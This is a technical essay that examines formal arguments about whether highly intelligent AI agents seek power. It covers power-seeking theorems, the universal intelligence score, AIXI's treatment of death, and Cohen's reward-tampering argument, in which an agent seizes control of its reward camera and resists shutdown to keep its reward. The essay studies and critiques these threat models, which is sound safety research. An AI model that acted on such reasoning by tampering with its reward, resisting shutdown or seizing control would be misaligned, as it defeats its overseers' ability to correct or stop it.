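Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* questions whether counting rearranged goals provides any evidence of how a real agent will behave. Suppose someone places a small positive value on helping an old lady across the street and a large negative value on robbing her. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more arrangements that favour crime, without making crime any more likely. Similarly, an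 agent that learned to value shutdown did not necessarily do so by luck.

This is a strong objection to predictions about an agent with one particular goal, including Krakovna and Kramar's. It is weaker against the argument from a high score, because Υ scores a policy across many environments, and the rearranged goals are among the tasks that count toward that score.

Thorstad also questions how the theorems count options. In one example, the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most goals, so designers could remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent might value all the sheep-counting states about equally and treat Dreamland much like shutdown, in which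 case the number of states doesn't show what the agent will do.

One can reply that the number of states isn't arbitrary, because it depends on which differences can affect an agent's observations and rewards. If goals assigned unrelated values to a thousand ways of counting sheep, optimal agents would often go to Dreamland. But if each goal gave them all the same value, they would count as one state. Likewise, if A, B and C always had the same reward, going right at the fork would be optimal for only half of goals.

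On this reply, the theorem holds, but much of Thorstad's point is correct. The side with more options is better for most goals only if those goals distinguish between the options, and we can't tell from the dynamics alone whether they do.

### Turner's doubts about trained networks

In the introduction to a 2022 dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. A year later, Turner wrote the note calling the earlier essay on the theorems practically irrelevant to alignment. Turner and Tadepalli had already mentioned the underlying problem in a footnote. Rewards change a network during training and so affect how it behaves later, but they don't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. A theorem about the best policy for a reward function may therefore not describe a network trained on that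 function.

The argument from a high score avoids part of this problem because it doesn't assume that the policy pursues reward. A look-up table that averages more than 0.77 in the fork must go right for at least half of reward functions, just as a planner must.

But this applies only to worlds in which the policy does well. If a network gets high rewards in training and then faces an unfamiliar choice about shutdown, those rewards don't limit what it will do. To predict its choice, we need either an assumption about how it generalises, such as Krakovna and Kramar's random pick of a goal, or observations of how trained networks behave in such situations.

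## How a policy can score high and avoid power

The argument that a high-scoring policy will seek power has four premises. The last is that the score weights all goals about equally. This premise is false for Υ, which halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. A policy can therefore do very badly in a complex environment, or give up power there, and hardly lower its score.

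### What a small shortfall guarantees

A policy's shortfall in an environment is the optimal value there minus the value the policy obtains. Multiplying each shortfall by its environment's weight and adding up the results gives the total weighted shortfall. No shortfall is negative, so no single term can be larger than the total:

```
2^(−K(μ)) × shortfall in μ  ≤  total weighted shortfall

shortfall in μ  ≤  2^K(μ) × total weighted shortfall
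```

The table shows what this guarantees for a policy with a total of 0.001.

| Complexity of the environment | Largest possible shortfall there |
|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.008 |
| 5 bits | 0.032 |
| 8 bits | 0.256 |
| 9 bits | 0.512 |
| 10 bits or more | no limit |

At 10 bits the formula gives 1.024, but a shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

Suppose the environment is a fork in which A has a reward of 1 and the other endings have none. A policy that goes left with probability p then has a shortfall of at least p. If the fork has a complexity of 5 bits, the policy can go left at most 3.2% of the time. At 10 bits, it can always go left. An environment with people, a shutdown button and an economy would be far more complex. At 1,000 bits, the bound would limit the policy only if the total shortfall were below about 10⁻³⁰¹.

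Even a total of 0.001 may be impossible. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two environments that differ only in the effect of the first action. In one, pressing the left button gives full reward forever and pressing the right gives nothing forever. In the other, the effects are swapped. Any policy's shortfalls in the two environments add to 1, so its total weighted shortfall is at least the smaller of their weights. If both had a complexity of 8 bits, no policy could have a total below 1/256, or about 0.004.

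AIXI has a shortfall for this reason too. A policy that scores 0.001 less than AIXI has a total shortfall 0.001 larger than AIXI's, so its bound is correspondingly looser.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that Υ is biased toward simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet according to the paper, performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score. A policy can fail in any one environment above 100 bits and lose less than 10⁻³⁰ from its score. But the number of environments nearly doubles with each extra bit, so failing in all the complex ones may lower the score noticeably.

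### Deference in one rare situation

A policy can also depart from its usual behaviour within an environment where it otherwise does well. Take two policies that act identically unless a particular history h occurs, and may act differently after it. Both have the same chance of reaching h, and they earn the same rewards whenever h doesn't occur. When it does occur, their later rewards differ by at most 1. Their scores therefore satisfy:

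```
difference in Υ  ≤  sum over μ of [ 2^(−K(μ)) × probability of h in μ ]
```

The right-hand side is the weighted probability of h. The inequality also follows from a lemma in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, which bounds the difference between two policies' values by the largest difference in the probabilities the policies give to any event. Here, that difference is at most the probability of h.

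Suppose a policy copies AIXI except after one particular conversation, in which an operator says she is about to switch the agent off and asks it not to interfere. After that conversation, the policy complies. If the conversation has a weighted probability of one in a million, the policy scores within a millionth of the maximum.

Detailed histories are usually improbable in this sense because the weighted probabilities of mutually exclusive histories add up to at most 1. If the operator could phrase her request in a million ways, the average phrasing would have a weighted probability of at most one in a million. Complying with every phrasing could lower the policy's score by more than complying with just one, but never by more than the weighted probability that any such request arrives.

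The same bound applies to a policy that complies with every other request and resists this one. We therefore can't infer from a near-maximal score whether an agent will defer or resist in a rare situation. More generally, the thesis points out that a policy can be close to optimal at the start without being close to optimal later. Υ adds up expected rewards from the start, so what a policy does after an improbable history barely affects its score, even if that behavior matters a great deal once the history has occurred.

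Behaviour in the distant future can also have almost no effect on a policy's score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version of Υ in which the agent discounts later rewards. They point out that a look-up table could store AIXI's actions for a fixed number of steps and then repeat one arbitrary action forever. With a discount rate of 0.99, the first 459 steps carry just over 99% of the total weight. A table that covered those steps would score within 0.01 of AIXI, even if its next action led to shutdown.

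### Unequal weights in the fork

In a simple environment, a policy can also avoid the side with more options if the weights favour the other side. Suppose each goal in the fork rewards just one ending. The goal that rewards L has 60% of the weight, and the goals that reward A, B and C share the rest equally. The table compares these weights with equal weights.

| | Equal weights | 60% on L |
|---|---|---|
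| Weight of the goal that rewards L | 25% | 60% |
| Weight of each other goal | 25% | 13.3% |
| Share of weight for which going left is optimal | 25% | 60% |
| POWER of L | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| POWER of the hub | 0.75 | 0.4 |

With 60% of the weight on L, an agent that knows its goal from the start should go left 60% of the time. An agent that learns its goal only after the first move should always go left, because going left earns 0.6 on average and going right earns 0.4. The best policy on this test therefore usually goes left, where it can reach one ending, rather than right, where it can reach three.

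This looks like intelligence without a drive toward power only if the policy is scored with the weights in the right-hand column and POWER is calculated with those in the left-hand column. If both calculations put 60% on L, L has more POWER than the hub, so going left seeks POWER. The conflict comes from using two distributions of goals, so two people who haven't agreed on a distribution could disagree about whether the same policy seeks or avoids power, even if both calculate correctly.

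As with the distribution that favoured shutdown, three of the four ways to place the largest weight would give the hub more POWER. Turner and colleagues compare such rearrangements to voters, and here the majority favours the hub. But a particular test uses only one arrangement, which may be the one that doesn't give the hub more POWER.

Using the same weights for both calculations doesn't remove every conflict. Suppose 60% of the weight is on a goal that gives L a reward of 0.6 and A a reward of 0.5, and 40% is on a goal that gives A a reward of 1, with no other rewards. Going left is optimal for 60% of the weight. But L has a POWER of only 0.36, while the hub has 0.70, because going left gains only 0.1 under the first goal and loses 1 under the second.

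### Simplicity weights and "most goals"

The permutation theorems count every rearrangement of a goal's rewards once, but a rearranged goal may be simpler or more complex than the original and so have a different weight in Υ.

For any goal where L is the best ending, swapping the rewards of L and A gives a new environment. The program for the old environment, plus an instruction to make the swap, describes the new one. If the instruction takes b bits, and we ignore the small fixed number of bits needed to combine the two pieces, the new environment is at most b bits more complex and its weight is at least 2⁻ᵇ times the old one's. Swapping L's reward with that of B or C works the same way.

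If each of the three instructions took 3 bits, the goals that favour going right would together have at least 3/8 as much weight as those that favour going left. The goals that favour going right had three times as much weight when every arrangement counted equally.

However many endings lie beyond the hub, this argument can't guarantee that the goals favouring that side have more weight than the goals favouring L. Each ending needs a different swap, and a longer list of swaps needs longer instructions to tell them apart. The fractions 2⁻ᵇ add up to at most 1, for the same reason that the weights in Υ do.

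This limits only what the argument guarantees, and the actual balance depends on which goals have short descriptions. Suppose a reference machine describes each goal by the route to the ending it rewards and divides the weight equally among the choices at each step. The goal that rewards L then has weight 1/2, and those that reward A, B and C have 1/6 each, so going left is optimal for half of the weight. With 100 endings beyond the hub, each would have weight 1/200 and the two sides would still tie. If the machine instead numbered the endings, with descriptions of equal length, going right would keep its full advantage.

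A few simple reward functions can outweigh a very large number of more complex ones. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that as few as one in a million reward functions might make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. If the one that favoured death were 20 bits simpler than each of the others, it would have about as much weight as all the others combined, because 20 bits correspond to a factor of about a million.

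Restricting the count to simple goals may also violate a condition of the theorem for retargetable decision-makers. As Krakovna and Kramar state the theorem, the rearranged reward functions must stay within the set of goals under consideration. A set limited to goals below some level of complexity could include a goal that rewards one easily described state but exclude the goals that reward states that are harder to describe.

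The comparison also depends on what counts as a separate state. An environment in Legg and Hutter's sense can base its rewards on anything in the history, including the agent's own past actions. Suppose the agent has the same number of actions available in every situation, and each sequence of actions counts as a different state. An agent at L can then keep reaching new states forever, just as one at the hub can. If goals assigned independent rewards to all these states, both positions would have the same POWER, and most goals would no longer favour either position.

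Simplicity weights might restore the difference, because a simple goal can't assign unrelated rewards to a huge number of button sequences. But some simple goals still depend on the sequence, such as one that rewards pressing the first button every time. The weights therefore make some pattern likely, but that pattern need not be a preference for more options.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* concludes that predictions of power-seeking need substantive assumptions about how agents learn and what environments they train in. Υ includes a substantive assumption about goals, but Legg and Hutter chose that assumption to reward good prediction, and it doesn't describe how developers select goals or how training produces them.

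### Any policy can score near the maximum on some machine

The weights in Υ also depend on the reference machine. Switching to another universal machine changes the complexity of anything by at most the length of a translator, which lets one machine run programs written for the other.

A similar guarantee holds for predictors. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors that use simplicity weights of this kind. If a translator of c bits is enough in each direction, changing the machine raises the relative weight of any hypothesis by a factor of at most 4ᶜ, or 16,384 for a 7-bit translator. The error bounds keep their form, but their constants may be large.

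Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee exists for AIXI. A predictor can recover from bad initial weights because it sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial weights make a safe action look disastrous, it may never try the action and find out otherwise.

Leike and Hutter's simplest construction is the indifference prior. A prior is a set of initial probabilities, and AIXI treats the weights as one. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and cares only about its first m steps. Leike and Hutter define a machine that uses the first m bits of every program as switches, one for each step. Each switch determines whether the machine reverses the agent's action at that step before passing it to the rest of the program. All settings of the switches have equal weight, so the agent's actions don't change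 the probabilities of its observations or rewards. Every policy therefore has the same score and is optimal. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The construction also stops working if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. To make AIXI follow a computable policy π, Leike and Hutter give most of the weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever takes a different action, this environment gives it no reward from then on. The ordinary mixture keeps a small share of the weight.

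With their parameter ε set to 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture about 1%. The argument then runs as follows:

1. While the agent follows π, both parts predict exactly the same observations and rewards, so no evidence can change their shares.
2. Departing from π earns nothing if the punishing environment is real and at most 1 otherwise, for an expected reward of at most 0.0099.
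3. Following π earns whatever the agent would ordinarily expect from π. AIXI therefore follows π as long as this is more than 0.01.

Suppose π always goes left in the fork. An agent with this prior could read and believe a description giving rewards of 0.9 at A and 0.05 at L and still go left, because it would expect to be punished for going right.

Under these constructions, an AIXI built for one machine can have a Υ score close to the minimum on another. For any AIXI, there is also a machine on which it scores almost 0 while other policies score almost 1. That machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which that AIXI's first action ends all reward and any other first action gives full reward forever.

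Any computable policy can score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the right machine. Leike and Hutter's example is a policy that does nothing. The same is true of a policy that takes the low-power side of every fork, if it is computable. A policy that scores near the maximum may still earn little, because the maximum itself may be low on a dogmatic machine.

The dogmatic machines can be fairly close to ordinary ones. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with only 7 extra bits. To run the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary machine, the translator has to include descriptions of the ordinary machine, π and ε, and a policy like "do nothing" has a very short description.

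Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is optimal under a definition that doesn't weight environments. The definition calls a policy optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a rival does better in one environment, there is another computable environment that leads both policies to the point where they first differ, then rewards the original policy and punishes the rival.

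### Proposed remedies

One response is to look for a natural reference machine, but two approaches that Leike and Hutter discuss don't settle the choice. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the stable distribution it required doesn't exist. Accepting only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine moves the problem to the choice of the standard.

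Alexander and colleagues study measures that treat rewards and punishments symmetrically, which would weaken the simplest dogmatic priors. If one environment punished every departure from "do nothing", a mirror-image environment with the same weight would reward every departure, and the two would cancel out. However, if the first reward revealed which of the two the agent was in, the threat of punishment would return in the punishing one.

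Averaging over machines doesn't avoid the choice either, because someone still has to choose the weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that, for prediction, averaging over all universal machines gives the same class of priors as using single machines. The paper's partial lesson for the search for natural machines is that a natural class can't allow arbitrary weights.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would converge on because it stands out. They could still write programs in their preferred languages and translate them for that machine. Other papers, such as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), assume a standard machine. Either approach would make scores comparable, but agreement on a machine wouldn't show that its weights were neutral with respect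 to power.

Another kind of remedy changes the agent. BayesExp, an algorithm by Tor Lattimore, interrupts AIXI's usual behaviour to explore whenever it expects to learn enough from doing so. Thompson sampling samples an environment from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then samples again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that both eventually do about as well as possible from wherever they are, though in somewhat different senses of "eventually". This standard, called asymptotic optimality, doesn't depend on the reference machine.

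But exploring can lower the score. In one example from the thesis, a known slot machine always pays slightly less than the maximum. Exactly one of many others always pays the maximum, and the rest pay nothing. With 100 others, a payout difference of 0.01 and 100 turns, always playing the known machine loses 1 unit of reward compared with always playing the best one. Thompson sampling loses about 50 because it searches for the better machine.

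Exploration can also destroy the agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated because it keeps exploring. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

Asymptotic optimality is also a weak standard for the question of power, because a policy that always goes left in the fork meets it even if A, B and C all have higher rewards. Once the agent has settled at L, it is doing as well as any agent could from there. Leike and Hutter make the same objection about traps in general.

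### What general avoidance costs

A policy can therefore avoid power and lose little score if it does so only in a rare situation or a single complex environment, or if the reference machine's weights favour avoidance. It will lose more than a little if it avoids power everywhere and the test gives substantial weight to forks where the larger side is usually better.

In the fork with a written description and independent uniform rewards, always going left lowers the average from 0.8 to 0.5, a loss of 0.3. The loss grows with the number of endings beyond the hub, to about 0.41 with nine and 0.49 with 99, and approaches 0.5 without reaching it.

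Suppose a test consists of 100 different forks, equally weighted, with three endings beyond each hub and rewards that vary in this way. A policy that always goes left averages 0.5. One that always goes left in k of the forks and is optimal in the rest averages 0.8 − 0.003k. A policy that averages at least 0.79 can therefore always go left in at most three forks.

If such forks made up only half of the test's weight, always going left would lower the overall score by 0.15. In general, it lowers the score by at least 0.3 times the forks' share of the weight. A high-scoring policy cannot generally avoid power if its total shortfall is smaller than this reduction.

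A test with many forks is informative about avoidance only if agents can also learn what the endings are worth before losing access to them. If agents never learned the rewards before reaching an ending, all policies would score the same, including one that always goes left.

The share of Υ's weight that goes to forks of this kind depends on the reference machine, and nobody can compute it exactly. Designers of a practical test have more control. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. A strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees and let the designers decide how often the larger side of a fork is rewarded. If they included many tasks that rewarded an agent for accepting shutdown, a policy would have to accept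 it in most of those tasks to score near the maximum.

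## What the agent with the highest score would do

AIXI has the highest universal intelligence score on any reference machine, provided it takes its weights from that machine. If a high score always came with a drive toward power, AIXI would have one, and its decision rule is exact enough to check whether it does.

### How AIXI chooses an action

After any history, AIXI chooses its next action in three steps:

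1. It updates its weights. After each observation and reward, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability the environment had given to what happened, then rescales all the weights.
2. It calculates the value of each possible action by looking ahead through everything it might observe next, everything it might do after that, and so on. At each later point, it assumes that it will take whichever action looks best given what it will know by then.
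3. It takes the action with the highest value.

The value in step 2 is:

```
Q(h, a)  =  sum over e of [ ξ(e | h, a) × ( r + value of the best action after h, a, e ) ]
```

Here h is the history, a is an action, and e is a possible next observation together with its reward r. The probability ξ(e | h, a) is the weighted average of the environments' probabilities for e.

Suppose only two environments are possible, and both are forks. The simpler one takes 3 bits to describe and the other takes 5, so the simpler one starts with four times the weight. In the simpler environment, the reward is 0.6 at L and 0.9 at A. In the other, it is 0.9 at L and 0.6 at A. B and C give no reward in either. Then a light comes on, which was 50% likely in the simpler environment and certain in the other, so the ratio of their weights falls to 2 to 1. The expected reward is now 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.7 for going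 left and 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.8 for going right and then to A, so AIXI goes right.

In this calculation, extra options raise the value of an action only if AIXI expects to know enough to use them. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, by Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi, first presents AIXI's rule in a form that omits this condition. That formula averages the best values AIXI could get in each environment if it knew which one it was in. Suppose every arrangement of the rewards in the fork is equally likely and the agent learns nothing before it reaches an ending. The formula then gives going right a value of 3/4 and going left a value of 1/2, so the agent would always go right. AIXI's actual rule, which the paper gives in its next equation, gives both moves a value of 1/2. The results differ because the first formula takes the maximum in each environment before averaging,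 as if the agent were about to learn which environment it was in.

AIXI's behavior also depends on the weights in its prior. A dogmatic prior like the one Leike and Hutter constructed would make it give up power at every fork, so the decision rule alone can't produce a drive toward power.

### Death as a reward of zero

Staying in operation is the simplest form of power, and AIXI's treatment of it comes from a technical feature of its weights. After certain histories, some programs on its list of environments run forever without producing another observation. The halting problem makes it impossible to remove them all, so the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1.

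Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. If the probabilities add up to 0.98, the estimate is 2%. Death here means the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that AIXI values every policy as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. The reward is 0 because an outcome missing from a sum adds nothing to it, so no designer has to choose that value.

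The choice between life and death therefore depends on where the other rewards lie relative to zero:

```
Rewards from 0 to 1:    staying alive averages  0.6,  death gives 0,  so the agent stays alive
Rewards from −1 to 0:   staying alive averages −0.4,  death gives 0,  so the agent dies
```

The only difference between the two lines is that one has 1 subtracted from every reward. In standard reinforcement learning, this would not change any choice. Here it does, because the reward for death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is ever negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once, as long as some other action is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes a certainly fatal action whenever it has one.

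POWER reverses too, so the reversal is not a switch from seeking power to avoiding it, though it looks like one. Suppose L in the fork represents death, with a reward fixed at 0, and the agent knows the rewards at A, B and C, which are independent and uniform over the range shown.

| Range of rewards at A, B and C | POWER of L | POWER of the hub | Goals for which the agent goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
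| 0 to 1 | 0 | 3/4 | none |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | −1/4 | all |

In the last row, death has more POWER than the hub, so the agent that goes left still moves to the more powerful state.

Legg and Hutter's formula has no negative rewards, so the AIXI that tops their ranking belongs in the first row. Death is the worst outcome for this agent, but it will still accept some risk of death. Given a choice between a certain 0.6 and a gamble with a 90% chance of 0.7 and a 10% chance of death, it would take the gamble, which has an expected value of 0.63.

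AIXI doesn't know its environment, and its estimate of the danger tends to fall over time. Suppose it gives equal weight to an environment with a 10% chance of death at every step and to a safe one that is otherwise identical. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. After 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the risky environment has fallen from 50% to about 11%, even if that environment is the real one. Only dying could raise that probability, and AIXI can't update its beliefs after it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero in the long run, given the actions it actually takes.

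The more risks AIXI survives, the less reason it has, by its own estimates, to spend resources guarding against them. This doesn't apply to dangers it has avoided. If one action is always fatal and another is always safe, AIXI keeps taking the safe one and gets no evidence that the fatal one is harmless.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent designed this way would destroy itself once it was competent enough, rather than improving itself toward superintelligence. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that it would be very hard to design a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself.

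The reversal also depends on equating missing probability with death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this the "mainstream" view and proposes an alternative, in which the missing probability represents ignorance about what happens next. A pessimistic agent would then assume the worst continuation. If rewards range from 0 to 1, that is a constant reward of 0, so the agent acts as it would if the missing probability meant death. Shifting the range to −1 to 0 lowers the worst continuation by the same amount as every other reward, so the agent's choices don't change. The paper adds that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism.

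### Intervening in reward

An agent can stay alive without gaining control over anyone else, but Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably seek such control to secure its own reward. In a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

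The agent's past rewards fit two explanations equally well. Its reward may depend on the number on the box or on the number that the camera sees. The designers want it to act on the box explanation. The argument that it would come to act on the camera explanation instead, with disastrous results, has six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person could.
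- It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes seeking information when that is worth the cost.
- It doesn't start out considering the box explanation far more plausible than the camera explanation.
- Testing the explanations costs it little.
- Its range of actions is rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
- It can beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

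The agent could test this by holding a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match what the camera saw, so the agent would reject the box explanation. From then on, its best plan would be to keep the number the camera sees high and prevent interference.

Tampering with the signal wouldn't be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. Even once the reward is at its maximum, more energy and better defences would always slightly improve the agent's odds of keeping it there. Cohen gives the example of protection against a comet. People need some of the same energy to grow food. The researchers concluded in The Decoder that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

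This conduct would fit the definition of a drive toward power. The agent would seek the same control over the same kind of signal, whatever the designers meant the reward to encourage.

AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions by construction, since it considers every computable explanation and plans with all of them in mind. Whether it satisfies the third depends on complexity. If the camera explanation takes 10 more bits to describe than the box explanation, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Ordinary experience never changes this ratio, because both explanations predict the same rewards. In a simplified case, a test is worthwhile if:

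```
probability of the camera explanation × gain per step × steps remaining  >  cost of the test
```

If the test means giving up 1 unit of reward and control over the camera would gain 0.1 per step, the test is worthwhile at a probability of 1/1,000 once more than 10,000 steps remain, and at one in a million once more than 10 million remain. In Cohen's example of a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is so much simpler than an explanation that includes the Earth and a computer running the game that a rational agent would never bother with the test. A program that can only move chess pieces would also struggle to find one.

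Even if all six assumptions hold for AIXI in some environment, little follows about other high-scoring agents. A world with cameras, computers and people is complex enough that a policy could avoid intervening there and still score almost as high as AIXI.

The interviewers raise Turner's objection that a trained agent may not pursue reward. Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and could then intervene in that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could become far better than people at maximising reward without trying to. The objection matters for trained networks but not for AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. Cohen's reply covers only those networks that must work out new goals as they go.

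The interviewers also bring up evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making most of them care about it directly. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on how people fare in the lives they actually live. A training algorithm with a model of the world could also test a policy in imagined situations, such as a world where contraception has just appeared.

Several of Cohen's own proposals describe agents that would violate one of the assumptions. An agent that counts only its next few rewards has little to gain from experiments or long-term plans, although it might try to stop the clock that limits its time. Another proposal seals the agent in a room with its human operator and counts only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves, so no plan can give it control over the outside world in time. A third, pessimistic agent judges each plan by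 the worst of its plausible hypotheses, so it avoids doing anything radically new.

In the interview, Cohen says that even an agent convinced of the box explanation might seek power to make sure that the world went well, so the mistake about the camera isn't the only possible source of the drive toward power. Cohen also doubts that a less capable agent would try to intervene, because it would expect people to shut it down. Such an agent is like the one in the fork whose chance of reaching the hub is too low to make going right worthwhile. Much therefore depends on whether lasting control is achievable, which the argument assumes without proof.

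### The argument from empowerment

Cohen's agent seeks power in order to get reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that universal AI would also seek power for its own sake, even when it brings no immediate gain in reward. Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a learning version of AIXI. AIXI searches through all its possible future plans, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions and picks the best next action given that prediction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

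The argument uses two policies. One is the optimal policy, π\*. The other is ζ, the weighted mixture of policies with which Self-AIXI predicts its own actions. The gap between them, written D(π\* ‖ ζ), is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero only if they are identical. The argument runs as follows:

1. Empowerment is hard to calculate exactly, so researchers often use an estimate called variational empowerment. The estimate relies on an approximate rule for inferring the actions from the results. It is never higher than the true figure and equals it when the rule is exact.
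2. Hayashi and Takahashi use ζ as the approximate rule and π\* as the exact one. This gives the equation below.
3. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π\* and the gap shrinks to zero.
4. Variational empowerment therefore reaches its maximum. They conclude that AIXI too "emerges as an agent that maximizes empowerment".

```
variational empowerment  =  empowerment  −  expected total of D(π* ‖ ζ) over the next k steps
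```

The argument fails at the last step because the maximum is taken over inference rules, with the agent's situation held fixed, and not over the states the agent could move to. For example, a gap of 0.5 bits could close for an agent at L or for an agent at the hub.

| | Empowerment | Estimate with a gap of 0.5 | Estimate with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 bits | −0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Hub | 1.58 bits | 1.08 bits | 1.58 bits |

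Both agents have maximised variational empowerment as the equation defines it, but the one at L still controls nothing and can't leave. Closing the gap makes the approximation exact without giving the agent any more control.

Earlier steps also have problems. Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches that of the optimal policy, but policies with the same expected reward can act differently. If L and A both give a reward of 0.5 and the other endings give none, a policy that goes left gets as much reward as one that goes right and then to A. The two policies never make the same first move, so D between them is infinite even though their values are equal. Convergence in value therefore doesn't determine which way the agent goes, which is what matters for power.

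The convergence in value is itself in doubt. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof relies on unjustified assumptions, and proposes a repair in which Self-AIXI sometimes acts at random. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, no universal agent is guaranteed in general to behave optimally eventually, though Hayashi and Takahashi say that AIXI does so in any environment to which it gives positive weight. AIXI's predictions can converge to the truth without its behaviour converging to that of an agent that knew the truth from the start.

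The substitution in step 2 is also questionable, because a policy gives the probability of each action before any results are known, while a rule for inferring actions needs the results first. In this setting, the later history includes the actions, so anyone who has it can read them there directly.

Acting optimally can also conflict with using all of one's empowerment. Suppose an agent at the hub knows that A gives a reward of 1 and that B and C give none. The optimal policy always goes to A, so its actions have no variety and convey zero bits. To convey the full 1.58 bits, the agent would have to choose A, B and C equally often, and its average reward would fall to 1/3. Hayashi and Takahashi sometimes use a softened policy that favours better actions but keeps some variety, whereas AIXI always takes the best action.

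Their appendix gives a further reason to doubt that the gap could act as a drive. Their version of Self-AIXI chooses the action that maximises:

```
estimated value of a  −  λ × ln[ π*(a) / ζ(a) ]
```

The paper explains that the added term doesn't change which policy is optimal and disappears once ζ matches π\*. The term therefore can't be what moves a fully trained agent toward empowerment. The paper also describes λ as positive in one place and negative in another. If λ is positive, the term penalises exactly the actions that the optimal policy takes more often than ζ does, which would push the agent away from the optimal policy.

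Suppose an agent gets a bonus, on top of its reward, of 0.2 for each bit of empowerment at the state it reaches next, and the reward at the fork is 0.9 at L and at most 0.6 beyond the hub. Going right is worth 0.6 plus a bonus of about 0.32, so the agent goes right and gives up 0.3 of reward. AIXI would go left, because it already counts any later reward that the extra control would bring. Hayashi and Takahashi give the example of two regions with equal short-term rewards, where an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer the one it can control better. This is true of an agent with a bonus, but not of the agent with the highest Υ.

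### When the agent is part of the world

AIXI's calculations assume that the agent is separate from its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare the agent to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but knows that nothing in the game can rewrite the player. A real AI system has limited computing time and runs on a computer that someone can unplug, upgrade or reprogram.

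*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, by Orseau and Ring, moves the agent into its environment in two stages, starting with its code and memory. At each step, the agent proposes the code it will run next, and the environment can leave that code unchanged, alter it or erase the agent. The code still runs on a machine outside the environment. Even at this stage, no agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments, because an environment's rewards can depend on the agent's code. It could give a reward of 0 forever to that code and 1 forever to any other.

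The other stage moves the computing inside as well. The environment now runs the agent's code, so it also determines how much thinking the agent can do between one moment and the next. The value of a history is then:

```
V(history)  =  sum over x of [ ρ(x | history) × ( discounted utility now + V(history, x) ) ]
```

Here x is the next content of the agent's part of the world, and ρ is a model of how the world develops. Unlike AIXI's rule, this equation has no maximum over later actions, because the world's workings produce the agent's actions. The only choice is which initial program to use, up to some maximum length, and the programmers make it before the agent starts.

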